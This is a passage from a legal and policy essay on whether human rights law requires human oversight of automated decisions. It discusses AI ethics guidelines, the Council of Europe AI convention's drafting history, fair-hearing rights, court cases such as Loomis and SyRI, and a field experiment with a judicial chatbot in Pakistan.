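These figures are good evidence that responsibility became a standard item in such documents. They are weaker evidence of agreement, because a survey of this kind counts mentions and gives a company's web page the same weight as a text adopted by many states. Guideline writers also read and borrow from each other, so the hundredth document to mention accountability adds less evidence than the tenth. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* records that all 193 member states adopted the 2021 text, which matters more for legal purposes.

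### Three families of reasons

The authors of these texts give three kinds of reason for involving a person, though they seldom separate them.

One reason to let a person step in is that systems make mistakes and people can catch some of them. The argument is strongest where nobody can repair the mistake afterwards, which would explain why UNESCO wants a human to make irreversible decisions. Singapore's data protection commission applied similar reasoning in its 2020 model framework, which offers organisations a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to help them decide how much to involve people. The EU group's trade-off between oversight and testing also fits this reasoning, because more testing can make up for less oversight only if the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

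This reason holds only if the person improves the result, and it can also count against human involvement. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, notes that people may have good grounds to insist on AI in services such as health care when a system performs to a higher standard than humans do. A patient would not then want a less accurate doctor to overrule the system.

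**Giving reasons and a hearing.** Someone who loses a benefit should learn why and be able to answer. Answering is useful only if the listener can understand the answer and change the decision, and the argument assumes that this listener must be a person. UNESCO's designated staff member fits this reasoning, as does the demand by UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, for a right to appeal AI decisions and have a human review them. The argument holds even if the model is very accurate, because claimants are also owed an explanation of correct decisions.

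The assumption that only a person can give a hearing is open to question, because software can now read a claimant's letter and revise its assessment. Anyone defending the assumption has to explain what a human reader adds. The OECD has become more cautious about explanations. Its 2019 text envisaged that people harmed by a system could challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Since 2024 the OECD has asked for plain information only "where feasible and useful", although those harmed should still get enough information to challenge the output.

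**Respecting dignity.** The EU group wrote that people should not be treated merely as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". On this view, letting a score decide someone's case fails to respect them as a person, however accurate the score is. UNESCO similarly holds that people "should never be objectified", though it says this about interactions with AI systems, such as care for the elderly, rather than about decisions specifically. Neither passage shows that a human decision-maker would do better, and a caseworker clearing a thousand flags a month may also treat claimants as objects to be sorted. Jobin and her co-authors found that the few documents mentioning dignity left it largely undefined.

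The three reasons can lead to different arrangements. Suppose an audit showed that only one in a hundred of the agency model's flags was wrong, and that the caseworker never caught the errors. Someone concerned only with error would remove the caseworker and spend the salary on testing. Someone concerned with a hearing would move the caseworker to appeals. Someone concerned with dignity might still object to the model making the decision at all, however well it was tested.

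### Values without duties

Critics object that these guidelines name values without assigning duties. The strongest evidence comes from Lane (2022), who is sympathetic to such guidelines. *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* examines 99 laws, strategies, principles and company codes available in English and adopted before June 2022. Lane drew most of them from two databases and does not claim the list is exhaustive. She concludes that many of the documents state that human rights apply to AI, but few make clear what is expected of states and businesses, and many have limited provisions for supervision and enforcement. These gaps directly affect remedies, because a victim can hardly hold a party to account without knowing what it was responsible for.

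Three years later, Shany similarly found that most international documents either state only general principles or go into technical detail without using the language of universal human rights.

The objection is fair for phrases such as "based on their roles", but less so for UNESCO's provision on review, because an agency can check whether it has a designated member of staff with power to correct decisions, and a claimant can find out. But the provision sets no consequence for an agency that has none. UNESCO recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". The OECD describes its own recommendations as political commitments that are not legally binding but that governments are expected to do their best to follow.

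Lane replies that ethics guidelines can still make binding law more precise. They sometimes explain how to achieve transparency or accountability in more detail than human rights law does, for instance by calling for audits or for assigning responsibility to specific actors, so human rights law may be able to "lean on" them. For example, a judge who accepts the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' 2008 comment on suspending benefits could use UNESCO's text to conclude that due process now includes access to reasons and a reviewer who can correct the decision.

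Lane shows that the two bodies of standards overlap, but she cites no court that has used an ethics guideline to interpret a treaty, so her case for this is largely about what could happen. A government could also object that interpretation would bind it to a text it accepted as voluntary. States raised a similar objection when the Human Rights Committee proposed giving its own decisions more weight. Shany warns against relying too heavily on judges and expert bodies to stretch existing treaties. He would instead draft an international AI bill of human rights, though he too recommends starting with soft law.

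Guidelines have had a clearer effect on legislation. The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted its definition of an AI system. A shared definition makes laws easier to compare but does not create a right to human intervention. The EU expert group's guidelines had a more substantive effect. Lane describes the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as building on them, and human oversight, the group's first requirement, became a legal duty in Article 14.

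In Denmark, an expert group proposed in 2018 that large companies declare their data ethics in their annual statements. Parliament amended the law in 2020, and since January 2021 large companies have had to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they have none. A company can meet this duty without letting anyone appeal to a human.

Such examples show that guidelines can become binding, but not how often they do. Norway's 2020 strategy encouraged industry to set its own standards, while Germany's Data Ethics Commission insisted that ethics cannot replace regulation where fundamental rights are at stake. Lane worries that a focus on ethics may draw attention away from human rights law, especially where the two set different standards.

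## Whether human rights treaties require human oversight

Soft law is easiest to enforce when a binding rule incorporates it, and for a few years the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence looked likely to do this for human review. Early drafts gave people a right to have a human review automated decisions about them, but negotiators removed it in stages before they finished the text in 2024. The argument that states must provide human oversight therefore rests mainly on the older general human rights treaties, none of which mentions it.

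### How human review left the AI convention

In December 2020, a committee exploring the case for a treaty published a feasibility study. According to *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (Amoroso, 2026), the study listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that matter for human rights but that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, the committee proposed a mandatory right to human review of decisions that public authorities make or inform with AI.

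The new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then began negotiating from its chair's proposal, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 7 gave people a right to human review whenever an AI system took or "substantially informs" a decision affecting their rights or legal interests. This would have covered the hypothetical welfare agency whether or not the caseworker's click counted as involvement, because a flag that the caseworker always confirms clearly informs the decision. Another paragraph required states to offer, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human in addition to or instead of the system.

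The right was weaker than it sounds because national law would have set the grounds on which people could use it, and Article 8 let states restrict it for reasons that included the country's economic well-being. A government could have tried to exclude small benefit claims because reviewing them costs too much.

Some states thought even this went too far. Japan, which took part as an observer, listed both provisions among those it found "too ambitious" and doubtful in practice, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

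A revised draft of January 2023 kept both provisions. By July the negotiators had removed the right to review, but states still had to offer the option of dealing with a human where appropriate. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December also dropped that option and kept only an opening phrase in Article 15 "recognising the importance of human review". The word "oversight" appeared beside it in brackets because the negotiators had not agreed on it. They deleted the opening phrase in the final reading.

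In March 2024 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard. In April its Parliamentary Assembly voted unanimously to ask governments to put human review back into Article 15, but the governments adopted the text without it.

Nobody has published an official explanation for the softer text. The drafting group met behind closed doors, which Amoroso calls a departure from the organisation's usual practice. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, finds that restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. Amoroso cites a press report that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions, and critics who saw the softer text as a concession to get the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel to sign.

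The Americans did have leverage. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States and several allies threatened not to sign, although the dispute was over private companies, not human review. When the report was published, the right to review had already been missing for months. The threat may explain the last deletions, but the report is weaker evidence about the first and most important one.

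### What the convention still requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 15, states must ensure that people have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. These must be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", which a reluctant government could read as requiring only the safeguards its law already contains.

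Article 14 is more concrete: people must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The 400 honest claimants would benefit from both, but neither article requires a person to handle the complaint. Article 8 requires "oversight", but the drafters meant institutional oversight such as audits, review boards and supervisory authorities.

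The demand for attributable responsibility became a treaty duty, while the demand for human oversight appears only in commentary. Article 9 obliges states to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts on human rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report to the convention describes the aim as clear lines of responsibility and the ability to trace decisions back to specific individuals or entities. But Article 9 lets states "maintain" existing measures, so a government satisfied with its current liability law may not need to change anything. The 2022 draft went further and called for a continuous chain of accountability and legal liability throughout a system's life.

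The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The European Union deposited that ratification on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed most recently, in June.

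The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs ratifications from three member states and one more from any signatory. A fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed but not ratified, so if negotiators did give up human review to win them over, they have so far gained no binding commitments from these four countries.

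### Why the explanatory report guides but does not bind

Human oversight remains in paragraph 103 of the explanatory report, where the drafters wrote that, when an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, the guarantees under Article 15 "should, for instance, include human oversight", such as review by people before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should have built-in limits it cannot override. The wording is nearly identical to a passage in the preamble of the EU's AI Act. Amoroso thinks this is probably because the two negotiations overlapped and the European Commission took part in both.

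Whether this passage binds anyone depends on the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it. Article 32 allows supplementary material, such as the negotiating record, but only to confirm that meaning or to settle it if it is still ambiguous or unreasonable.

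The report does not count as context under Article 31 because its drafters stated at the start that it does not provide an authoritative interpretation and serves only to help people understand the convention. Without that statement, there would be a fair case for treating it as context. Government experts wrote it, no state appears to have formally objected, and Ian Sinclair, a leading commentator on the Vienna Convention, gave the Council of Europe's explanatory reports as a prime example of context. Amoroso contrasts it with the report on the 2018 protocol to the data protection convention, a report that does count as context because the member states' ministers expressly endorsed it.

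He concludes that the new report is supplementary material under Article 32. A judge may consult it because "effective procedural guarantees" is vague, and will find that human oversight is the only example the drafters gave. But "should, for instance" is the language of a recommendation. The negotiating record is also supplementary material, and it supports the same reading because it shows that states considered a right to human review and chose not to grant it.

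### The argument from foreseeable risk

Amoroso accepts that the convention does not oblige states to provide human oversight. He argues that they must provide it anyway under general human rights law, and that the convention should follow suit. The deletions do not defeat this argument by themselves, because under Article 21 nothing in the convention limits human rights obligations that states already have. The argument runs as follows:

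1. States must adopt rules that minimise foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting people's rights create such a risk.
3. Human oversight reduces the risk.
4. No technical safeguard can do the same job.
5. States therefore have a positive obligation to require human oversight.

The case law of the European Court of Human Rights solidly supports the first premise. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the Court held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because officials had not acted on an expert warning about the gas. Amoroso concedes that the doctrine grew out of industrial and environmental dangers, and he extends it to AI by analogy.

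The Court has also applied positive obligations to computer records, which makes the analogy closer than his examples suggest. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her patient file. The Court found that Finland had failed to protect her private life because the hospital had neither restricted access properly nor kept an adequate log of who had opened the file.

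Amoroso overstates the duty when he writes that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures". The Court usually asks whether a state took reasonable and appropriate measures, which is a lower standard.

The second premise is easy to accept for the welfare agency, where 400 people a month lose income through the model's mistakes. It is less clear how serious a risk must be to trigger a duty to adopt a specific safeguard, and the leading cases involve deaths. Under the European Convention, a benefit that national law grants can count as property, but the Court gives governments wide latitude in social and economic policy. Amoroso is suitably cautious and claims only that such systems "may well qualify".

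Amoroso bases the third premise on the fact that people and machines fail differently. He writes that because AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what the data mean, they make errors their developers cannot anticipate, whereas a person who understands the data can notice that a result makes no sense. He cites research on how AI systems fail, but none showing that a person in the loop prevents those failures "in most cases", as he claims. Other empirical studies measure how often reviewers catch errors.

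Amoroso's own conditions for effective oversight narrow the premise considerably. Overseers need the power to approve or override outputs while the system is running, training in how it typically fails, and an interface that explains its suggestions. They also need an employer who does not punish them for disagreeing with the machine or rush them through the work. The caseworker who confirms a thousand flags a month has the power to override them but meets few of the other conditions. If the premise holds only when these conditions are met, the duty it supports is a duty to meet them, and a state could not discharge it merely by putting a person in front of a screen. Where mistakes are especially serious, Amoroso suggests that two people may have to check independently.

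### Whether only a person will do

The argument depends most heavily on the fourth premise. Amoroso holds that automated processes cannot replicate the distinctive features of human judgement and are unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future, and that automated self-checks therefore cannot remove the need for human oversight. He cites no comparison of human reviewers with automated checks on the same decisions.

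Some checks need no human judgement. Software can compare claims with payroll records, as HMRC's child benefit pilot did, to see whether a parent is still working in Britain. A month's notice also protects claimants before any review, because it gives families time to send in proof.

General AI models can now also do much of a reviewer's work, such as reading a claimant's letters, comparing them with tenancy and payroll records, and drafting an account of the discrepancies. Amoroso would reply that they do not understand what they read. But the duty in his first premise is to reduce risk, and a safeguard that catches wrongful suspensions does that whether or not it understands them. To show that machines cannot replace people here, he would need evidence about the errors that people and machines each miss.

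Automated checks have weaknesses that favour human review. They work best on questions with a right answer that can be checked, such as whether a parent was in the country on a given day. Whether an officer had "reasonable grounds" to suspect someone who moved house three times is partly a matter of judgement, and no database contains the answer. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes, particularly if both are built on the same general model, and someone who learns to fool one may fool the other.

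Human review can therefore be worth having even if other safeguards could replace it. Suppose a careful reviewer would catch 70 per cent of the agency's wrong flags and an automated records check would catch 80 per cent. The reviewer alone would leave 120 honest claimants without money each month, and the check alone would leave 80. If the two make their mistakes independently, using both would leave 24. A state that could protect another 56 claimants a month by adding a reviewer to the check at modest cost would struggle to show that refusing to do so was reasonable.

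This revised argument does not need the fourth premise, so better technology does not refute it outright, but the duty it supports is weaker. Whether the state must add the reviewer depends on how many errors that person would catch, how much harm the errors do and what the review would cost, and the answer could change as automated checks improve. Amoroso's version is also temporary, since he calls human oversight irreplaceable only "at present".

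### A duty to protect by whatever means work

A government could accept the first three premises and still deny that it must use human reviewers. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned deadly mudslides, the European Court held that a state may in principle choose how to fulfil its duty, and may still fulfil it by other means if it omits one particular measure. Articles 15 and 16 of the AI convention also support the government's position, because they describe a result and leave the method open. The guarantees in Article 15 must be "effective", and under Article 16 states must seek to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed".

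On this reading the duty is to protect people effectively, and human oversight is one way to do it. The government has some flexibility, but it must show that its alternative works. In the Finnish case the hospital's failure was technical, so access controls and a proper log could have met the duty without human review. A supervisor who never checked who was opening files would not have protected the nurse any better.

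Of the two readings, the duty to protect effectively has the firmer legal basis. It still favours human oversight, which the drafters give as their example in paragraph 103. A state that omits human oversight from a system affecting people's income or liberty can expect a court to ask what it provided instead. The welfare agency has neither a working human check nor a substitute, so it could not answer that question.

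The argument so far treats oversight as a way to prevent errors. Arguments based on fair hearing or dignity do not rest on the fourth premise, so if they succeed, they could require human involvement even where a machine makes fewer mistakes.

### The case for a new instrument

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany thought a right to a human decision was hard to connect to existing rights to privacy, free expression or due process, so embedding it in human rights law would mean creating "a brand new human right". He was optimistic that this was already happening.

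Shany's 2025 white paper gives further reasons not to rely on interpretation alone. States wrote the existing rights for other purposes, and stretching them to cover opaque or non-human decision-makers risks overloading them. Existing law also depends on complaints from individual victims, who often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them. Claimants who never learn that a model flagged their claims will not bring the cases in which a court might adopt Amoroso's argument.

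Shany's proposed remedy, an international AI bill of human rights, would contain seven principles. The problems he surveys include access to AI, bias, opacity, manipulation, accountability, and human decision and interaction. The demand for human decisions could conflict with access to AI if the bill phrased it as a ban on automated decisions, since some people will want a machine to decide. The two are compatible if people may choose a human, and Shany mostly describes the demand as one to opt out of automated decisions or challenge them before a person.

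Many human rights lawyers dislike new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which each addition makes it easier for governments to treat all human rights as mere aspirations. Shany also reports concern about the legal and political risks of admitting a gap in current law. If campaigners say that current law does not protect people from automated decisions, a government can quote them in court against a claimant who argues that it does. Amoroso's approach avoids both problems, but claimants must then rely on judges who may not agree with him.

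One answer to the worry about rights inflation is that a new instrument need not invent rights. Shany cites the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities as an example of adapting general human rights to people in a particular situation. A bill could similarly adapt existing rights by spelling out what a fair decision about benefits requires when a model is involved. A free-standing right to a human decision in every important matter would be harder to defend in this way.

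The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the convention's principles, including human dignity, transparency and accountability, can guide how human rights standards develop. Courts could then draw on the convention when they interpret older treaties, much as Lane suggested for ethics guidelines.

### Article 22 as a candidate human right

In his 2023 article, Shany also gives a test for distinguishing human rights from ordinary legal rights. Under this test, a human right belongs to everyone, does not depend on a person's status or conduct, cannot be permanently taken away, and creates duties for states. He treats the first two criteria as aspects of universality. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, is the best-known candidate for such a right, but it meets the test only in part.

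Regardless of status, Article 22 protects anyone whose data an organisation subject to the GDPR uses for such a decision, including foreigners, people without residence permits and people with a fraud conviction. But the GDPR applies only to organisations established in the EU and to some outside it that deal with people there, so Article 22 does not protect applicants for the South African grant.

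Inalienability is the hardest criterion of a human right for Article 22 of the GDPR to meet. A person can lift its prohibition on solely automated decisions by explicit consent, although that person keeps the right to human intervention afterwards. Legislators can also rewrite the article by ordinary procedure, as Britain has already done.

The result for state duties is mixed. EU countries must maintain an independent data protection authority and let people go to court, and their own agencies must obey the article. But these states may also authorise automated decisions by law, subject to "suitable measures" that they choose themselves. This condition appears looser than the necessity and proportionality test for restricting a human right.

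Shany adds that new human rights usually need broad political support, and he admitted in December 2023 that lawmakers proposing a right to a human decision seldom claimed to have that support. He expected this to change as more countries adopted such rules. A week after his article appeared, the Council of Europe published the draft that no longer included the option of dealing with a human. He had also cited the 2022 American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which included opting out in favour of a human, as a sign of progress. It has since been abandoned, as he notes in the white paper. Vaguer wording still attracts wide agreement, such as the "effective human oversight" to which UN members committed in the Global Digital Compact.

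Shany hopes that the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly will adopt a resolution recognising the right and defining its contents. The drafters would have to choose among a ban on certain automated decisions, a right to opt out and a right of appeal, since existing laws contain all three.

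## Reasons, a hearing and the human judge

Amoroso's case for human oversight depends on people catching errors that machines miss, but the argument from fair procedure, which is much older than computers, does not.

The argument starts from the idea that nobody may decide arbitrarily about another person's rights. To avoid being arbitrary, a decision-maker must listen to the person affected and decide for reasons that the person can learn and dispute. A model's output is not a reason, and nothing the person says can change it. A human must therefore make the decision, or at least hear the person afterwards and decide again.

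Suppose a claimant at the hypothetical welfare agency scores 0.83 mainly because she moved house three times in a year to escape a violent partner. The formula has no input for explanations, so her score would stay at 0.83 even if she explained why she moved. A caseworker who listened to her could see that the moves do not point to fraud.

### What makes a decision arbitrary

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, family and home (article 17) and arbitrary arrest or detention (article 9). In a general comment of 1988, the Human Rights Committee said that an interference can be arbitrary even if a law permits it, because it must also be reasonable in the particular circumstances. Only the authority that the law designates may decide to interfere, and it must decide case by case.

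Calculating each score from the claimant's own data may not amount to treating claims case by case, though the agency could argue that it does. The data cover only what the developers chose to record, and what is reasonable may depend on something they left out, such as the violent partner. An agency whose caseworkers confirm everything may also breach the rule about the designated authority, because the software company then in effect makes the decisions, and no law designated it.

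Article 9 is stricter. In 2014 the Committee wrote that "arbitrary" covers injustice, lack of predictability and lack of due process, and that detention before trial must rest on an individual finding that it is reasonable and necessary. A risk score is based on how often people resembling the defendant reoffended, which is some evidence about this defendant but not yet a finding. Article 9 also contains the Covenant's clearest hint that a person must decide, because it requires police to bring an arrested suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer" with judicial power. The drafters were plainly thinking of people, although in 1966 they had no reason to exclude machines.

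### A tribunal at one stage

Article 14 entitles people to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when they face a criminal charge or when a "suit at law" settles their rights and obligations. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) counts the determination of social security benefits as a suit at law, so the 400 honest claimants can rely on the article. Each side must be able to contest all the other side's arguments and evidence, which is hard for a claimant who cannot find out what a score is based on. The court must normally publish its essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning.

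However, the comment requires a tribunal only "at least at one stage of the proceedings". Article 14 therefore allows the agency to let a model stop payments if claimants can then take the dispute to a tribunal. A family that waits four months for its hearing has received what article 14 requires, even if it lost its home in the third month. Protection before payments stop has to come from other sources, chiefly the economic and social committee's view that suspension requires due process. Article 14 gives claimants no protection where national law grants no entitlement to the benefit.

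So the Covenant supports a hearing after the decision better than it supports a human decision from the start. Even this weaker conclusion assumes that the tribunal consists of people.

### Secret scores in court

Judges have had to decide how much a person may learn about a score that counts against them, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on every scale, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five under supervision. The company that made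 COMPAS kept the formula's weights secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program had reached the rating.

Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his constitutional right to an individualized sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed because he could check his questionnaire answers and his record for mistakes, and because the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that judges must give independent reasons, and that reports must carry warnings, including one that the method is secret.

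This reasoning has a weak point, because a defendant who checks the inputs can show that an answer is wrong but not that it should count for less in the score. If the score had no effect on the sentence, the judge did not need it, and if it had some effect, Loomis could not challenge how it weighted his answers.

Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, calls COMPAS the most notorious example of a biased judicial tool, because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk as white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica based that figure on scores from a Florida county that used them mainly for decisions about release before trial. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same reoffending rate for both groups. Both claims can be true, because an imperfect score cannot equalise both measures when recorded reoffending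 rates differ between the groups. A defendant needs access to the method and its error rates to argue either point.

Secrecy also affects evidence at trial. Satterthwaite reports that American courts admitted evidence from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, in 200 criminal cases, while its developers withheld the source code as a trade secret.

A Dutch court was less tolerant in a case about SyRI, a government system that combined records from several public bodies to pick out people for investigation of benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated article 8 of the European Convention, because it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and respecting private life. Without the model, nobody could check whether it discriminated,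 which was a serious worry because officials had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them.

A SyRI flag had no direct legal consequence, and officials investigated before anyone lost a benefit, but the Dutch court still struck down the scheme. Britain's benefits department similarly says that a bank flag alone does not decide a claim. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, that would not be a complete answer.

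In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained how much a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found her credit too poor. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be adequate. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

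The agency could meet this standard by telling the claimant that her score would have fallen below the threshold with one move instead of three. The agency can check this explanation by running the model again, so it is more dependable than most accounts people give of their own decisions. But the explanation does not justify the score. The claimant would know that the moves counted against her, but she would still need somewhere to argue that they should not have.

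None of these judgments required a human to make the decision. The Wisconsin court relied on the trial judge's own reasons, while the Dutch and EU courts focused on whether anyone could examine the system. Together they support a duty to give reasons, but they do not establish that only people can fulfil it, a claim that is strongest for decisions made in court.

### The claim that a judge must be human

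Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concludes in a non-binding July 2025 report to the General Assembly (A/80/169) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". She extends this to small claims, because a person with little money may depend heavily on a small sum. In criminal justice, she recommends that predictive analytics never serve as a basis for prosecution or detention, which goes well beyond *Loomis*.

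Satterthwaite states the conclusion as her own view rather than deriving it from the text of article 14. Her reasons come largely from judges she consulted. Some said that cases such as family disputes need sensitivity and human understanding. Others thought that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Judges have an obvious interest in the answer, though this does not make them wrong.

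The 2007 general comment could support a firmer argument for requiring a human judge. It explains independence through rules on judges' qualifications, appointment, pay, pensions and security until retirement, all of which assume a person. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a court is not independent if the government can control or direct it. The rules may exist to shield people from pressure, and software has no career to threaten, but whoever trains, buys or updates a judging model could change its decisions without dismissing anybody. Satterthwaite describes a milder form of this control in China, where AI tools evaluate judges' decisions and give them an incentive to conform to the model's outputs.

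The Committee also criticised some countries' use of anonymous "faceless judges" in terrorism trials. A defendant who does not know who is judging cannot object to a conflict of interest, and neither can one who does not know who shaped a model. The analogy is limited because the Committee was objecting to a set of abuses that included closed hearings and restrictions on defence lawyers.

The Committee treats the competence, independence and impartiality of a tribunal as an absolute right. If these qualities require a human judge, a backlog of cases could not justify an exception. Otherwise, a government short of judges has a strong incentive to try automated ones.

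### The myth of verification

Most court systems that allow AI say the judge remains in charge and must check the tool's output. In a section headed "the myth of verification", Satterthwaite doubts this is enough. A judge cannot look inside a model to see whether flawed or discriminatory data shaped its answer. And if the judge has to repeat the tool's work to check it, the tool saves no time.

The second objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. To check whether a cited case exists, a judge only has to look it up. This check is worthwhile because a study Satterthwaite cites found that legal research tools from two major publishers gave false answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, though newer versions may do better. To check whether a summary of 4,000 pages of evidence left something out, the judge has to read all of them. Verification is therefore least likely to catch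 omissions, which can decide a case. Satterthwaite gives the example of a summary that plays down part of the evidence, leading the judge to disregard that evidence.

She also expects AI suggestions to change how judges write. A judge who disagrees with a system's proposed outcome may feel obliged to explain why, while one who agrees need not say much. UNESCO, whose training toolkit for judges she draws on, sees this as a threat to reasoned decisions. Combined with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without proper checking, this may mean that having a human in the loop no longer guarantees that the decision was the judge's own.

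### Pakistan's judges and their chatbot

In 2025, Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed judges' use of AI in *Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed*. As Satterthwaite quotes it, the court held that people regard justice as legitimate because they believe another person "truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". But according to Courting the Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan*, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah also wrote that AI should be "welcomed with careful optimism". The court's argument depends on what the public believes, so it would weaken if litigants came to trust machines.

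Justice Shah had also supported JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistani trial judges. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested it in the first large field experiment of its kind. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, a search engine finds the ten most relevant passages among about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and passes them to the model, which cites them in its answer.

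The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and six lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without the chatbot. Judges trained to use the chatbot sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had it but took only the general course.

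Courts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where the first round of training reached about one judge in five, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would normally provide, because court records exist only by district. The researchers therefore compared districts with many and few trained judges, and they had only one year of records after the training. A low appeal rate may also mean that losing parties could not afford to appeal. The rate at which higher courts reverse the judgments is a better test, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years to observe.

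The chat logs are more directly relevant to the right to a human judge. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of the law or of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and asked the chatbot to write or edit something. In another fifth, they left the substance to the chatbot, asking which decision was right or having it produce reasoning or whole orders with little input of their own. Because the figure counts prompts rather than judgments, it does not show that chatbots decided a fifth of the cases. But a litigant reading a signed judgment could not tell which kind of prompt the judge had used. Training appeared to lead judges to use chatbots for narrower tasks, after they had already made up their minds.

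### How far courts already rely on AI

Practice in other countries is often permissive too. Some states have begun using, or are considering, automated decisions under a judge's supervision in high-volume disputes such as air passengers' complaints. In Brazil more than 80 million cases await judgment, and Satterthwaite notes that many people there think faster decisions justify the risks of AI. She accepts that such trade-offs can be justified after public consultation, provided a human judge remains available.

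Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges in the United States. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 per cent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 5.4 per cent did so daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026). Because fewer than a quarter responded, the share among all federal judges could be quite different.

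Private arbitration has gone furthest in using AI to resolve disputes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for this purpose. The parties to an arbitration normally agree to it, so arbitration offers little guidance on what a state may impose on people who have not agreed.

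State practice can affect a treaty's meaning if it shows that states agree on an interpretation. Practice on AI in courts does not show such agreement. Governments that use AI in their courts mostly keep a judge in charge, but few have said whether they do so because article 14 requires it or because they think it wise.

### Whether a model can give reasons

The claim that a model's output is not a reason fits a fraud score such as 0.83, which is only a number, but it no longer fits every system. A language model can write a judgment that cites precedents and responds to the losing side's arguments. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, notes that such opinions can be hard to distinguish from human ones, but he objects that the reasons in them may not be what produced the result.

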